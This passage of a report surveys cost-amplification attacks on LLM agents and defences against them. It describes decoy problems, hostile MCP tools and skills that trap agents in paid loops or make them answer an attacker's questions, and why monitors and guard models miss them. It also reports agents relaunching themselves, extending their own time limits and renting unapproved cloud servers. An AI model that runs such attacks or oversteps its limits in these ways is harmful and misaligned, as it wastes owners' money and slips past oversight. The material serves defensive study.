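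Li and colleagues tried two other defences on a more powerful server. One watched for repeated phrases and stopped replies that seemed to be stuck. It slowed the service from the start and held out for only a few dozen attack prompts, because the long replies were not simple repetition. The other defence gave each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, then paused it and sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker but delayed honest users who needed long answers. Several attackers at once could still clog the queue. Because paused requests resume later, this method helps other users more than it helps whoever pays the bill.

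### Filtering documents and limiting effort

A host can also try to remove a decoy before the model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial and open-source products that screen for malicious prompts, and none flagged the attack. A decoy contains no forbidden content or strange strings, so these products had little to detect.

GPT-4o then filtered each document to keep only what was relevant to the question. The test used reasoning puzzles on which the target model scored 60% with clean documents. When the decoy was written to fit the document, filtering returned the amount of reasoning to about normal, but accuracy fell to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With a general decoy, reasoning stayed about six times higher than normal and accuracy fell to zero, apparently because the filter kept the decoy and removed the puzzle's story.

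Paraphrasing the document worked better. Reasoning fell to half its normal level with the general decoy and was 1.5 times normal with the fitted one, with accuracy of 50% and 40% respectively. These percentages are rough, because accuracy under attack with no defence was 100%, well above the clean score. The experiment also didn't test filtered clean documents, so it doesn't show the downsides of filtering when nobody is attacking. Some attacks don't need a separate problem that a filter could remove. *CODE* (2026) describes one that plants contradictions in a document collection, which the model then tries to resolve.

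Monitoring the model's reasoning might catch a decoy, since the model solves it there, but customers often cannot see the reasoning. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes RADAR, another tool for whoever runs the model, which looks for signs of uncontrolled reasoning in how the model distributes its attention while writing.

Customers can usually set a reasoning model's effort level. In Kumar and colleagues' test of o1, reasoning under attack fell from 10,180 tokens at high effort to 4,940 at low effort. Low effort therefore weakened the attack but did not prevent it, since the model still used 14 times as many reasoning tokens as with a clean document. They do not report accuracy at each level, so the effect of low effort on accuracy is unknown. The loss may be small for some tasks. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* cites work in which longer reasoning made answers less accurate because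 models were distracted or followed misleading patterns. This is only weak evidence for limiting effort on hard maths or programming.

Some systems could set the effort automatically, with more for difficult inputs. *Inducing Overthink* similarly suggests that providers limit each user's tokens and adjust the limit to the estimated complexity of the reasoning. If the estimate includes text that an attacker wrote, a decoy can raise the limit meant to contain it. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the effort from the user's question alone. This would probably work well for a factual question, but the work needed for a request such as "fix the bug in this project" is hard to estimate until the agent has read the files.

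## Tools and skills that keep an agent calling

A maximum output length limits the cost of one model call, so an attacker who wants to cause a larger loss has to make the agent call the model more times. A hostile tool can do this by repeatedly reporting partial progress and requesting another step before it returns the result. The user sees a finished task and a correct answer, but not the extra calls.

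### How a tool prolongs a run

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and supplies the descriptions and results that the model reads. Whoever writes that text can influence how many tool calls the agent makes, even without access to the model, the host or the user's question.

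Suppose an attacker takes over the search service in the archive example, and the report the user wants is on the first page of results:

1. The agent requests a search. The server finds the report but keeps it back. It returns a message that the search is partly complete and needs another request.
2. The model treats this as normal progress and sends the next request. The server requires each request to contain a long piece of filler, which the model has to write at output prices.
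3. If the model shortens the filler, the server returns an error and asks for the same step again. The owner pays for the retry, and the agent gets no closer to the end.
4. After a number of steps that the attacker chose, the server returns the report and the agent gives it to the user.

Messages from the intermediate steps stay in the history, so they also raise the input cost of every later call. The model has little basis for refusing these steps, because legitimate services also split results into pages, ask clients to check back on slow jobs and require several steps of verification.

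A skill can set up the same loop with instructions for a procedure that the agent must follow and a bundled script that checks each step. An ordinary document gives an attacker less control because it can't respond to what the agent does. It can contain instructions to repeat an action or open another document, but it can't block a result the agent gets from elsewhere.

### Correct answers at a much higher price

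In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned benign MCP servers into malicious ones by changing only the text the model reads. A search program tried many small wording changes and kept those that made runs longer while the task still succeeded. The researchers then tested the malicious servers on six models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen3. They used a simulator and 464 queries from the tool-use benchmarks ToolBench and BFCL.

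Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, on BFCL. It wrote an average of 87 output tokens per query with the honest servers and 57,255 with the hostile ones, or 658 times as many. At Fable 5.2's output price, this would raise the output cost per query from a third of a cent to $2.29. Seed-32B had the smallest relative increase, 66-fold on ToolBench. It wrote more under attack than Mistral Large, at 85,037 tokens per query, but its factor is lower because it already wrote 1,298 with the honest servers.

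Most tasks still succeeded when the servers were hostile. Llama 3.3 solved 98.1% of the ToolBench tasks with honest servers. With hostile ones, it looped and still answered correctly in 96.2% of cases. The largest drop was from 95.4% to 76.3%, for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. The hostile-server figures exclude runs that reached the right answer without looping, so the real drop in accuracy may be smaller.

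OverThink's decoy problems, which work within a single call, produced at most about 13,000 output tokens per query in the same simulator. An attacker may not need the search program to exceed that. On ToolBench, a hostile server with hand-written text made Llama 3.3 produce 71,032 tokens per query, compared with 81,830 for the optimized version. With Qwen3, the hand-written text succeeded in only 51% of cases, compared with 81% for the optimized version.

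A company that hosts its own model loses capacity to the loop. On Zhou and colleagues' hardware, the attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same server.

The simulator probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The tools returned fixed placeholder results, and each task needed only one tool. An agent with only a search tool has to write the filler itself, whereas many working agents could run a program to generate it.

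Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents of that kind in *Clawdrain*. They built a hostile skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer, and installed it in complete OpenClaw systems with three commercial models. An attacker could publish such a skill in OpenClaw's public registry or hide it in software that an existing skill depends on. The table compares an ordinary request with the strongest of three versions of the attack.

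| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, under attack | Cost, ordinary request | Cost, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 (16.4 times) | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 (2.9 times) | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 (5.1 times) | 18.7 cents | $1.01 |

Input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 across all three versions. An earlier version of the paper reported a factor of six to seven, which other papers still quote.

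Some of the agents used scripts to avoid writing all the filler themselves. Gemini wrote part of it directly, then generated the rest with a short script. DeepSeek used a script almost from the start, so its input stayed at about 150,000 tokens however much filler the skill required. Scripts kept the output small, and Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens under the strongest attack. But each extra step still sent OpenClaw's lengthy standing instructions and the growing history back to the model, and this accounted for most of the cost.

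Claude's run under the strongest attack was costly and never returned the expected result. OpenClaw had to compress the history partway through. The dollar figures in the table are upper bounds because they ignore discounts for cached text. About 95% of Claude's input in that run came from the cache, so the real bill would have been well below $1.01.

Whether the owner notices the attack depends partly on the interface. A chat window may show the repeated tool calls, but a terminal that displays only short progress messages can hide them. A scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the logs. In one successful Gemini run, the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds, a delay that a person waiting for a news headline might notice. A bloated skill can also cost money without causing a loop, because OpenClaw puts the text of every enabled skill into the prompt on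 every call.

*SkillBloat* (2026) reports similar increases for coding agents. Its most effective hostile skills raised total token use by an average of 5.4 to 10.2 times across four combinations of agent and model. The largest increase on a single task was 76-fold. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

### Loops that spoil the task

A cruder attack orders the agent to repeat its last action. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added such an order to the user's request in 144 test cases covering more than 300 tools. Another language model simulated the tools, so the agents couldn't affect real accounts. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

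These figures measure failures, not tokens or money. An agent caught in this kind of loop continues until it reaches the host's step limit, so the tokens and money it uses depend mostly on that limit.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for data files. The instruction to repeat succeeded in 90% and 85% of cases when it was part of the user's request. An attacker usually can't edit that request, so the results for outside text are more relevant. The instruction succeeded in only 20% of cases when it was in an incoming email, and never when it was in a data file. But when the Gmail agent acted on output from a data agent that the attacker controlled, the loop started in 80% of cases.

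The models in these tests are several generations old, and current ones are probably better at ignoring a plain instruction to repeat an action. The later attacks instead present each extra step as something the task requires. The agent still returns the correct answer, so the user has no reason to look at the logs.

### Extra work that benefits the attacker

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives its publisher free use of a model at the victim's expense, whereas simply running up the victim's bill earns an attacker nothing directly. The tool does its stated job but holds back the result and returns an unrelated question from the attacker. The agent treats the question as part of its task, answers it and calls the tool again with the answer. The tool then passes the answer to the attacker and returns the original result to the agent.

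The researchers tested this with four models and several agent frameworks. The users' tasks came from two standard benchmarks, and the attacker's questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 77% of the attacker's questions correctly on average, compared with the 87% its makers report for the exam. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 44% correctly, about half its usual score.

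One added question used on average 18.6% as many tokens as an ordinary request. Token use normally varies by more than that between runs, so an owner would have trouble noticing the increase in the total. In one set of tasks, Gemini used fewer tokens under attack (71,965) than without it (78,106) because the agent happened to take a different route. With browser tools, the attacker could insert up to eight questions in a row before token use left its normal range.

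The attacker gains much less than the victim loses. Most of the added tokens came from reprocessing the agent's history, and only a small part went into the answer. The attacker therefore needs many victims to make the scheme worthwhile, and can reach them by publishing a tool that works as advertised, waiting until it is popular and then switching on its hidden function.

### Why the amplification factors cannot be ranked

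*Persistent Billable State* reports the largest factor in this research, 14,293. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some hostile and some harmless, on six model families. Some of the hostile tools returned large results from the start, while others returned results that started small and grew later.

| Study | Setting | What it counts | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Simulator | Output tokens | Same queries with an honest tool | 66 to 658 times |
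| *Clawdrain* | Complete OpenClaw systems | Input tokens | Ordinary request | 2.7 to 16.4 times |
| *Persistent Billable State*, main test | Real model services with test tools | Input tokens | First call of the same session | Up to 14,293 times |
| *Persistent Billable State*, four-turn test | Real model services with test tools | Cost after caching | Harmless session of the same length | 0.88 to 1.31 times |
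| *LeechHijack* | Several agent frameworks | Tokens for one added question | Ordinary request | 18.6% extra |
| *Breaking Agents* | Simulated tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Failed tasks | Same tasks without the attack | 15.3% to 59.4% |

The same attack can produce very different amplification factors, depending on what is measured. Suppose the archive agent would normally find its report in three calls, and a hostile server stretches the run to 30. Total input rises from 21,000 tokens to 2.235 million, which is 106 times the normal run. *Persistent Billable State* instead divides the total by the first call's input, which gives a factor of about 1,100. If the model writes 100 tokens in each call, its output, which Zhou and colleagues counted, rises only tenfold. With successful caching at Fable 5.2's prices, the input bill rises about 15-fold, from 12 cents to $1.89.

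A short first call makes the *Persistent Billable State* factor very large. If that call has 100 tokens, a session with 1.43 million input tokens has a factor of about 14,300. In Dong, Lu and colleagues' tests, even an ordinary OpenClaw request took at least 13,000 input tokens because OpenClaw sends so much standing text, so an attack there starts from a much larger base.

Dividing by the first call doesn't reliably separate attacks from normal use. For Llama 3.3, the median factor was 42 in harmless sessions and 40 under the most direct attack, because the model soon stopped calling the tool. One harmless GPT-4o session had a factor of 209, higher than any GPT-4o mini session under that attack.

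### What decides the bill

The owner's loss is the extra cost per session multiplied by the number of affected sessions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues could calculate list prices for 78 sessions. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than 10 cents. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session, which cost $0.025. That ratio is a rough guide at best, because only nine of the priced sessions were harmless and they used a different task.

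Session length probably explains much of that gap. In a separate test, the researchers compared hostile and harmless sessions of four turns each, with five sessions per condition. The most expensive attack cost 1.31 times as much as the harmless version. One attack that began with small results cost 12% less, probably because four turns gave it too little time to grow.

In the padding test with filler on all three pages, the attacker planted 1,200 tokens and the customer paid for 2,430, about 2 cents at Fable 5.2's uncached price. Extra turns add up quickly. If the same padding continued through a 60-call run, the excess would reach 708,000 tokens and cost $5.66. Controls on what the host carries forward are meant to stop this growth.

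An attacker therefore has a reason to stay plausible. Llama 3.3 ended all nine sessions of the most direct attack within two turns, with an average factor of 23. When the tool sent small results first and larger ones later, the average factor was 386. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, sessions with more turns generally had higher factors, with a correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation arises because the measure adds up the input from every turn.

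An attack that raises a request's cost by a smaller factor can still add more money if the model is more expensive. In Dong, Lu and colleagues' strongest attack, the cost of a request rose about 15-fold with Gemini and about fivefold with Claude, but at list prices the attack added 27 cents to the Gemini request and 82 cents to the Claude request. Under attack, Claude used twice as many input tokens as DeepSeek and cost about 45 times as much.

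The number of sessions matters most when each loss is small. An agent that runs every hour and loses $3.40 each time would cost its owner about $2,450 in a 30-day month. Matching the $82,314 that the thief in the Mexican case spent in two days would take about 24,000 such sessions. This suggests that a stolen key is the quicker way to cause a large loss. However, the researchers set their own caps on turns and spending, so a hostile tool could cost more than $3.40 in a long session on an expensive model.

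None of these experiments measures how often such attacks happen. Zhang, Xia and colleagues explicitly leave open how common the attacks are and why anyone would carry them out.

### Why checks on meaning miss the loop

A check on the final answer can't detect a loop if the answer is correct. Checks on the agent's intermediate text do little better, because most look for harmful content or a change of goal, and these attacks can work without either.

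Zhou and colleagues first tried a perplexity filter, but the hostile messages scored well within the range of ordinary tool descriptions. The researchers then asked each model to watch for suspicious behaviour in its own work and had two safety models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, judge the full record of each run. All three methods caught fewer than 3% of the attacks, although they often flagged OverThink's decoys. The decoys are easier to detect because they visibly depart from the user's question, whereas a request to complete the next step looks like part of the task.

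*Breaking Agents* found a similar gap with a simpler check, in which the model judged whether an instruction was harmful or broke the rules. The check caught every attempt to steal data but none of the orders to repeat an action. When the researchers asked instead whether the instruction would cause a malfunction, the model still caught only 20% of the complete requests containing such an order.

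Inspecting a tool before installation is also unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran two security scanners on their hostile tools. One scanner gave the same results for the benign and hostile versions. The other raised a single warning, a false alarm about the maths symbols in a calculator's description.

They had more success with a model that read the whole log after each run. When instructed to look for a hidden attack through tool calls, it caught 61% of the hijacked runs on average and wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. Its detection rate ranged from 96% in one simple setup to 39% in OWL, a framework that produces more complicated logs. Instructing it to look for any unnecessary work raised detection to almost 100%, but it then flagged 81% of honest runs too, because honest agents also do unnecessary work. A review after the run is also too late to prevent the spending.

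The underlying difficulty is that a step can be valid and relevant but not worth paying for. As Zhang, Xia and colleagues argue, judging whether a tool's result is acceptable is different from deciding whether it justifies more spending. The second decision depends on how much the run has already cost and what it has achieved, neither of which can be determined by checking one message at a time.

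A host can cap tokens or calls without recognizing an attack. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on both limited the cost, but the attack still succeeded against most models because the loop could adjust to the cap and use most of the allowance. A lower cap saves more money, but if it stops the run before the last step, the user also loses the answer the server was withholding.

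## Agents that loop, retry and launch themselves

A hostile tool can prolong a run because the host has no firm rule about when to stop. Ordinary events can prolong a run for the same reason. The program may try again each time a model replies in the wrong format or a tool returns an error, and two agents may keep answering each other.

Hou and colleagues call this defect an infinite agentic loop, a path that keeps leading back to costly steps with no effective limit. Despite the name, most of these loops probably end after a round or two in normal use, but nothing guarantees that they will.

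A maximum number of rounds, a time limit or a token budget bounds a loop because it applies regardless of what the model writes. An exit that depends on the model's output, like the one in the Bisheng project's web-search loop, does not guarantee that the loop will stop.

### A planner that keeps asking

One of the loops that Hou and colleagues found is in LiteRAG, an open-source project with a planner that uses a model to plan its work:

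1. The program asks the model for a plan in a set format.
2. It tries to parse the reply, which means converting the text into a structure the program can use.
3. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks again.
4. If parsing succeeds but the program rejects the plan, it also asks again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a plan that the program can read and accepts.

The code has no maximum number of attempts, no time limit and no token budget. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of attempts is then:

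1/(1 − p)

If one attempt in ten fails, the planner averages about 1.1 requests per plan, and a developer testing it would see nothing wrong. If 99 in 100 fail, it averages 100. If a particular task makes every attempt fail, the loop never ends. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply, each attempt costs 2 cents at Fable 5.2's prices. At one attempt every five seconds, the loop costs $346 a day.

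A limit of five attempts would fix this and rarely interrupt legitimate work. If one attempt in ten fails, five failures in a row happen once in 100,000 plans. The real figure is probably higher, because a request that has failed once is more likely to fail again, but many of the runs the limit stops would not have finished anyway.

To exploit the loop, an attacker needs an input that pushes p close to 1. Hou and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the code or the tools and can only supply normal input, such as a request, a document, a web address or a support ticket. An honest user's awkward request can have the same effect.

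The researchers found a similar loop in a virtual assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries. The added message may lead the model to answer, so this loop may end sooner than LiteRAG's, but it also makes each attempt slightly more expensive than the last.

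### The accounting agent

Like a failed parse, a failed tool can start a loop. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A global financial-services company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000.

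That is more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.33 each, enough to buy over 400,000 input tokens at Fable 5.2's price. A model would normally need far longer than a quarter of a second to process that much text, so the calls probably ran in parallel, or many of them went to other expensive services. The agent spent over $800 a minute. A spending cap that took ten minutes to start working, as Google's did in AI Studio, would have let the agent spend more than $8,000 first.

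The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions. A spending limit would have reduced that damage only by stopping the agent sooner. Churchill recommends having such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a separate check apply them.

Churchill recommends controlling spending by checking a limit before each paid action and stopping to ask for help when an error can't be resolved. In Churchill's example, a limit stops the agent at call 200. At the average price, those calls would have cost about $670 and taken less than a minute.

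Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because nobody attacked the agent. That is probably too strong, since a test with damaged records might well have exposed the loop, and anyone able to put a damaged record in the ledger could have started it deliberately. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the details, but the sequence closely resembles the retry loops that Hou and colleagues found in public code.

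### How common unbounded loops are

Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 open-source agent projects with IAL-Scan, a tool that analyses a program's code without running it. It maps how model calls, tools and agents can trigger one another, including through connections that an agent framework makes automatically. It then looks for loops that reach a costly operation and checks whether a limit applies to each one.

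This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reviewed the relevant code and filtered out the candidates that looked safe, which left 74. Two of the researchers read each one and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had missed.

| What repeats without a limit | Confirmed loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 25.0% |
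| Tool calls | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 | 20.6% |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the program as input | 7 | 10.3% |
| Agents run again by a runner, evaluator or other agent | 5 | 7.4% |

The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up API costs. Nineteen could also fill the model's context window, and five could use up an outside service's rate limit.

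The popular frameworks already offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers leave them out, turn them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program. LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the confirmed loops. In both, programmers often create a loop by connecting components, without writing an explicit loop in the code, which makes a missing limit easier to overlook. Their popularity may also explain part of the total.

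The 47 affected projects are only 0.7% of those searched. This is a lower bound, for several reasons:

- IAL-Scan covers only Python projects built with eight frameworks, and it struggles with unusual custom code.
- Hou and colleagues also had Codex and GPT-5.5 look for loops without IAL-Scan. The two flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not, and seven of them turned out to be real loops.
- The model that filters the candidates is inconsistent. In two repeat runs on the same code, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.
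- The search leaves out loops that page through results, which are usually harmless. A hostile server can keep offering another page.
- It also leaves out agents that make no progress although their code looks sound. A host has to detect that while the agent is running.

A loop also counts as covered if the framework has a default limit, even if a run could spend a lot before reaching it. However, "confirmed" means that the researchers found the defect in the code, not that the loop has ever run out of control or cost anyone money.

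Checking for these loops before release takes little time and few tokens. IAL-Scan averaged 31 seconds and 4,200 tokens per project. Codex, working alone, used about 34 times as many tokens, found 50 of the 68 loops, and timed out or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects.

### Limits that miss the loop

Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns to write a report. When it finishes, the program running it sends the report to an evaluator. If the evaluator rejects the report, the program starts the writing agent again and resets the turn count to zero. The writing agent never exceeds its limit, but the outer loop can continue forever.

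If the writing agent's history grows like that of the archive agent, ten calls use 245,000 input tokens and cost $1.96 without caching. A hundred rejected reports cost $196 without reaching any limit. To bound the outer loop, the program needs to count rejections or keep a running total that does not reset when the inner agent restarts.

Limits at different layers also multiply. If the program allows five drafts, each draft allows ten turns, and the client software tries each model call up to three times, one report can lead to 150 attempted calls. Each limit looks modest in its own settings file, and different people may have chosen them.

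Luo, Dai and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with memory and disk space (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security 2026). They tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. Their tool, AgentDoS, first finds the places in an agent's code that store data. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that reach those places, and AgentDoS refines the requests until the agent stops responding or the test runs out of time.

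AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of these vulnerabilities now have numbers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws. AutoGPT, the best-known agent in the test, had seven vulnerabilities.

One of the agents could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. It stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 MB, and it ended each chat session after about ten turns. But it never deleted the files, and all sessions shared the same disk, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions and adding files until the disk was full. Luo and colleagues gave agents with no stated requirements a 10 GB disk, which about 34 300 MB downloads would fill.

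How long an agent keeps its data affects how an attacker can exhaust its memory or disk. If the agent frees memory after each reply, the attacker must fill it with a single request. If it keeps data until the session ends, many small requests in one session are enough. If it never deletes the data, the requests can be spread over any number of sessions, and ordinary users may eventually fill the disk by accident. In the five best-known agents, 62% of the permanent data examined was logs and similar records for developers, and the rest came from tools, such as downloaded files.

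A model's context window sometimes acts as an accidental limit, because a conversation that outgrows it can't continue. This limit protected one of the storage points that Luo and colleagues examined. Another agent kept its history in memory but by default did not send it to the model, so the history could grow until memory ran out.

These vulnerabilities cause crashes, and the study did not measure financial costs. But on a service that adds storage automatically, the same defect could increase the bill instead of causing an outage. The 80% rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because the study tested popular web services on the minimum recommended hardware with files of up to 30 GB.

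AgentDoS found nothing in Bisheng, the project with the unlimited web-search loop described earlier. An agent can pass a thorough test for one kind of exhaustion and still be vulnerable to another. Luo and colleagues also warn that overly strict limits could stop a literature review before the agent has downloaded all the papers.

### Agents that start more agents

Self-invocation means that a run can start further runs, for example by starting sub-agents, scheduling a job or launching its own program again. The number of model calls can then grow much faster than in a single loop, because each new run can start others.

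If each agent starts b others, down to a depth of d below the first, the total number of agents is:

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

If each agent launches three more, to a depth of five, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. If each makes ten calls like those of the archive agent, their input costs $713 in total without caching. A limit of $2 per agent would not stop any of them, since each spends $1.96. One more level would bring the total to 1,093 agents. At a depth of five, launching two agents instead of three would cut the total to 63.

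Limits on depth and on the number of children per agent also limit the total number of agents, but that total can be far higher than the person who set the limits expects. A direct limit on the total is easier to understand. But one agent may do much more work than another, so an agent and all its descendants also need a shared budget to limit their combined resource use.

Scheduled jobs spread the growth over time. Suppose a daily agent ends each run by scheduling another daily job to follow up on its work, and nobody removes the old jobs. The number of runs doubles every day, from one on the first day to 1,024 on the eleventh. Each run may be short, cheap and successful, so a budget that resets with each run would not detect the growth.

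An event can also restart an agent. An agent that runs whenever a file changes will trigger itself if it edits that file, like the photo function that saved its output to its own upload folder. AWS can stop some of these loops by counting how many runs come from one event. A host needs a similar record of which run started which, and it must keep that record intact when an agent starts work through a scheduler or an outside service.

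The best-known early case of an agent restarting its own program is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024. It used language models to design machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results in a paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that in one run the model added an instruction to the experiment code that relaunched the program. The number of running processes kept growing until a person intervened. Another run saved a copy of its work after every training step and took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

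When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the model tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiment faster. This doesn't require any wish to keep running, because the model's job was to edit code until the experiment worked, and it edited the time limit like any other code that stood in the way. A limit that a separate process enforces, with settings the agent can't change, would not have this weakness. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a restricted environment with limits on storage and internet access.

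Self-launched work is still easy to miss. Workloft, the company where Churchill works, runs agents unattended for days at a time. In September 2026 it reported that 115 background jobs had run unseen. The jobs had detached from the process that started them, so they did not trigger the checks Workloft had attached to that process. Workloft now uses a separate monitor that looks at what long-running background jobs leave on disk.

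Agents that are already running can also multiply each other's work. *CORBA* (2025), short for contagious recursive blocking attacks, describes a message that makes an agent repeat a useless step and pass the message on to other agents. Each recipient does the same, so the system stays busy without doing useful work. The attack worked in the multi-agent frameworks AutoGen and Camel, with agents connected in various patterns. The message can look harmless, which makes it hard for a model's safety training to stop.

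The cost depends heavily on how many agents can contact each other. If ten agents each send the message to the other nine, they produce 90 messages in a round, and their owner pays for a model to read each one. A cap on total messages would contain the cost even if no filter recognized the attack. None of the 14 unbounded conversations that Hou and colleagues found had such a cap.

### The agent that scanned a hobby network

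An agent with a cloud account can also multiply its costs by renting machines. In May 2026 an AI agent tried to join DN42, a private network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, to scan it. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30 (Lan Tian, 2026, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*).

The agent had rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a small rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Nobody had set a spending limit or required a person to approve new machines. The operator asked the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill from $6,531 to $1,894.

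The bill comes to $272 an hour, or $54 per server. AWS normally charges far less than that for a machine of this size, so other charges probably made up most of the total. Outgoing traffic, which AWS bills separately, may be one of them. Limiting the number of servers might therefore have saved less than it seems, and a limit on model tokens would not have counted any of the AWS charges.

The incident was also partly deliberate. Lan Tian describes efforts to mislead the agent, waste its AWS traffic and catch it in "tarpits", traps designed to keep an automated visitor busy. The agent and its operator had created the exposure by renting oversized machines without a limit, which gave other people an opportunity to make it worse.

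The task had no natural end. One of the address ranges that Lan Tian discusses, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses, and scanning them all at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. Someone therefore had to choose a small part of the range to scan, and that choice should have determined how much hardware to rent. The agent also spent time on work that had little to do with scanning, including a website about how people behaved in DN42's chat channel.

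Billing data would probably have arrived too late to help. AWS's activity log records the start of a new machine within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026), and by then the operator had already shut the agent down. An alert triggered by the log could have reached the operator while most of the money was still unspent, if someone was available to read it. Requiring approval before each machine started would have worked even if nobody was watching, because the agent would have had to wait.

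## Quotas, meters and watchdogs in earlier computer systems

Operating systems, online services and blockchains needed limits on runaway work long before AI agents could run up a bill. The designers of each limit had to decide what to meter, who would meter it and what would happen when the allowance ran out. Anyone designing a resource governor can learn from their choices and from the ways people got round them.

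### Unix limits and the fork bomb

Unix is a family of operating systems that began around 1970, and its best-known descendant is Linux. A Unix system runs each program as one or more processes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, meters each process and limits its memory, processor time and other resources. A process that tries to allocate too much memory gets an error and may be able to continue without it. A process that uses up its processor time gets a warning signal, and the kernel kills it if it keeps running.

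Unix gives each resource a soft limit, which the kernel enforces, and a hard limit, which is the highest value to which a process may raise the soft limit. These terms have a different meaning in resource governors. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit, setrlimit, prlimit*, an ordinary process can lower its hard limit but can't raise it again. A program can therefore lower its own limits before starting untrusted code, which inherits them.

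A limit on each process fails when a process can start others. If each may use one gigabyte of memory, 50 of them may use 50 gigabytes. A fork bomb is a program that starts copies of itself, each of which does the same ("fork" is the Unix operation that copies a process). If the number doubles each time, 15 rounds turn one process into 32,768, for many years the usual maximum on Linux. The copies can be tiny, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, a program can easily reach the maximum number of processes without reaching any memory limit. The machine then can't start any new process, including the program an administrator would use to stop the bomb.

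Unix systems can also limit how many processes one user may have, and further forks fail once the user reaches that number. According to the Linux man-pages, processes with certain administrator privileges are exempt, so the limit does not stop a fork bomb that has those privileges. The limit also applies to the whole account rather than to each job. If someone runs a website and an experiment from the same account, a fork bomb in the experiment can prevent the website from starting new processes.

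Linux control groups let the kernel meter all the processes of one job as a single group. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a fork bomb can't exceed the group's limit by creating more processes. Sarai (2015), who wrote the code that counts processes, made each group's total include the processes in all the groups inside it. If a group with a limit of 100 contains three smaller groups with limits of 50 each, the three can run only 100 processes between them. According to a note in the Linux kernel source, a process also can't escape its group's limit by moving into one of the smaller groups.

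The limit applies only to creating processes. An administrator can still move existing ones into a full group, which takes the count over the maximum. Reaching the limit doesn't end a fork bomb, because the existing copies keep running and keep trying to fork. If an administrator kills them one at a time, the remaining copies fork to replace them. Linux can kill every process in a group in one operation, which avoids the problem.

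### KeyKOS and allowances that a program can pass on

KeyKOS, an operating system from Tymshare, went into commercial use in 1983. Tymshare sold computer time to customers who did not trust one another. As Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues explain in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, the company needed more accurate accounting than any existing system offered.

A KeyKOS program could act only through keys, which were references that gave it the right to use something. It could copy a key it held and pass the copy to another program, but it could not forge a key, so it could not pass on a right it lacked. The same rule covered processor time and storage.

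KeyKOS rationed processor time with meters, which Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues describe in *Security in KeyKOS* as counters that run down while a program uses the processor. A program's key to its meter let it use the time but not change the amount. When the meter reached zero, the program stopped without losing data, and it could continue once someone added time. The kernel also alerted a "meter keeper", a separate program that could apply the owner's chosen policy. A keeper might refill the meter for an important job but leave an experiment stopped until someone had looked at it.

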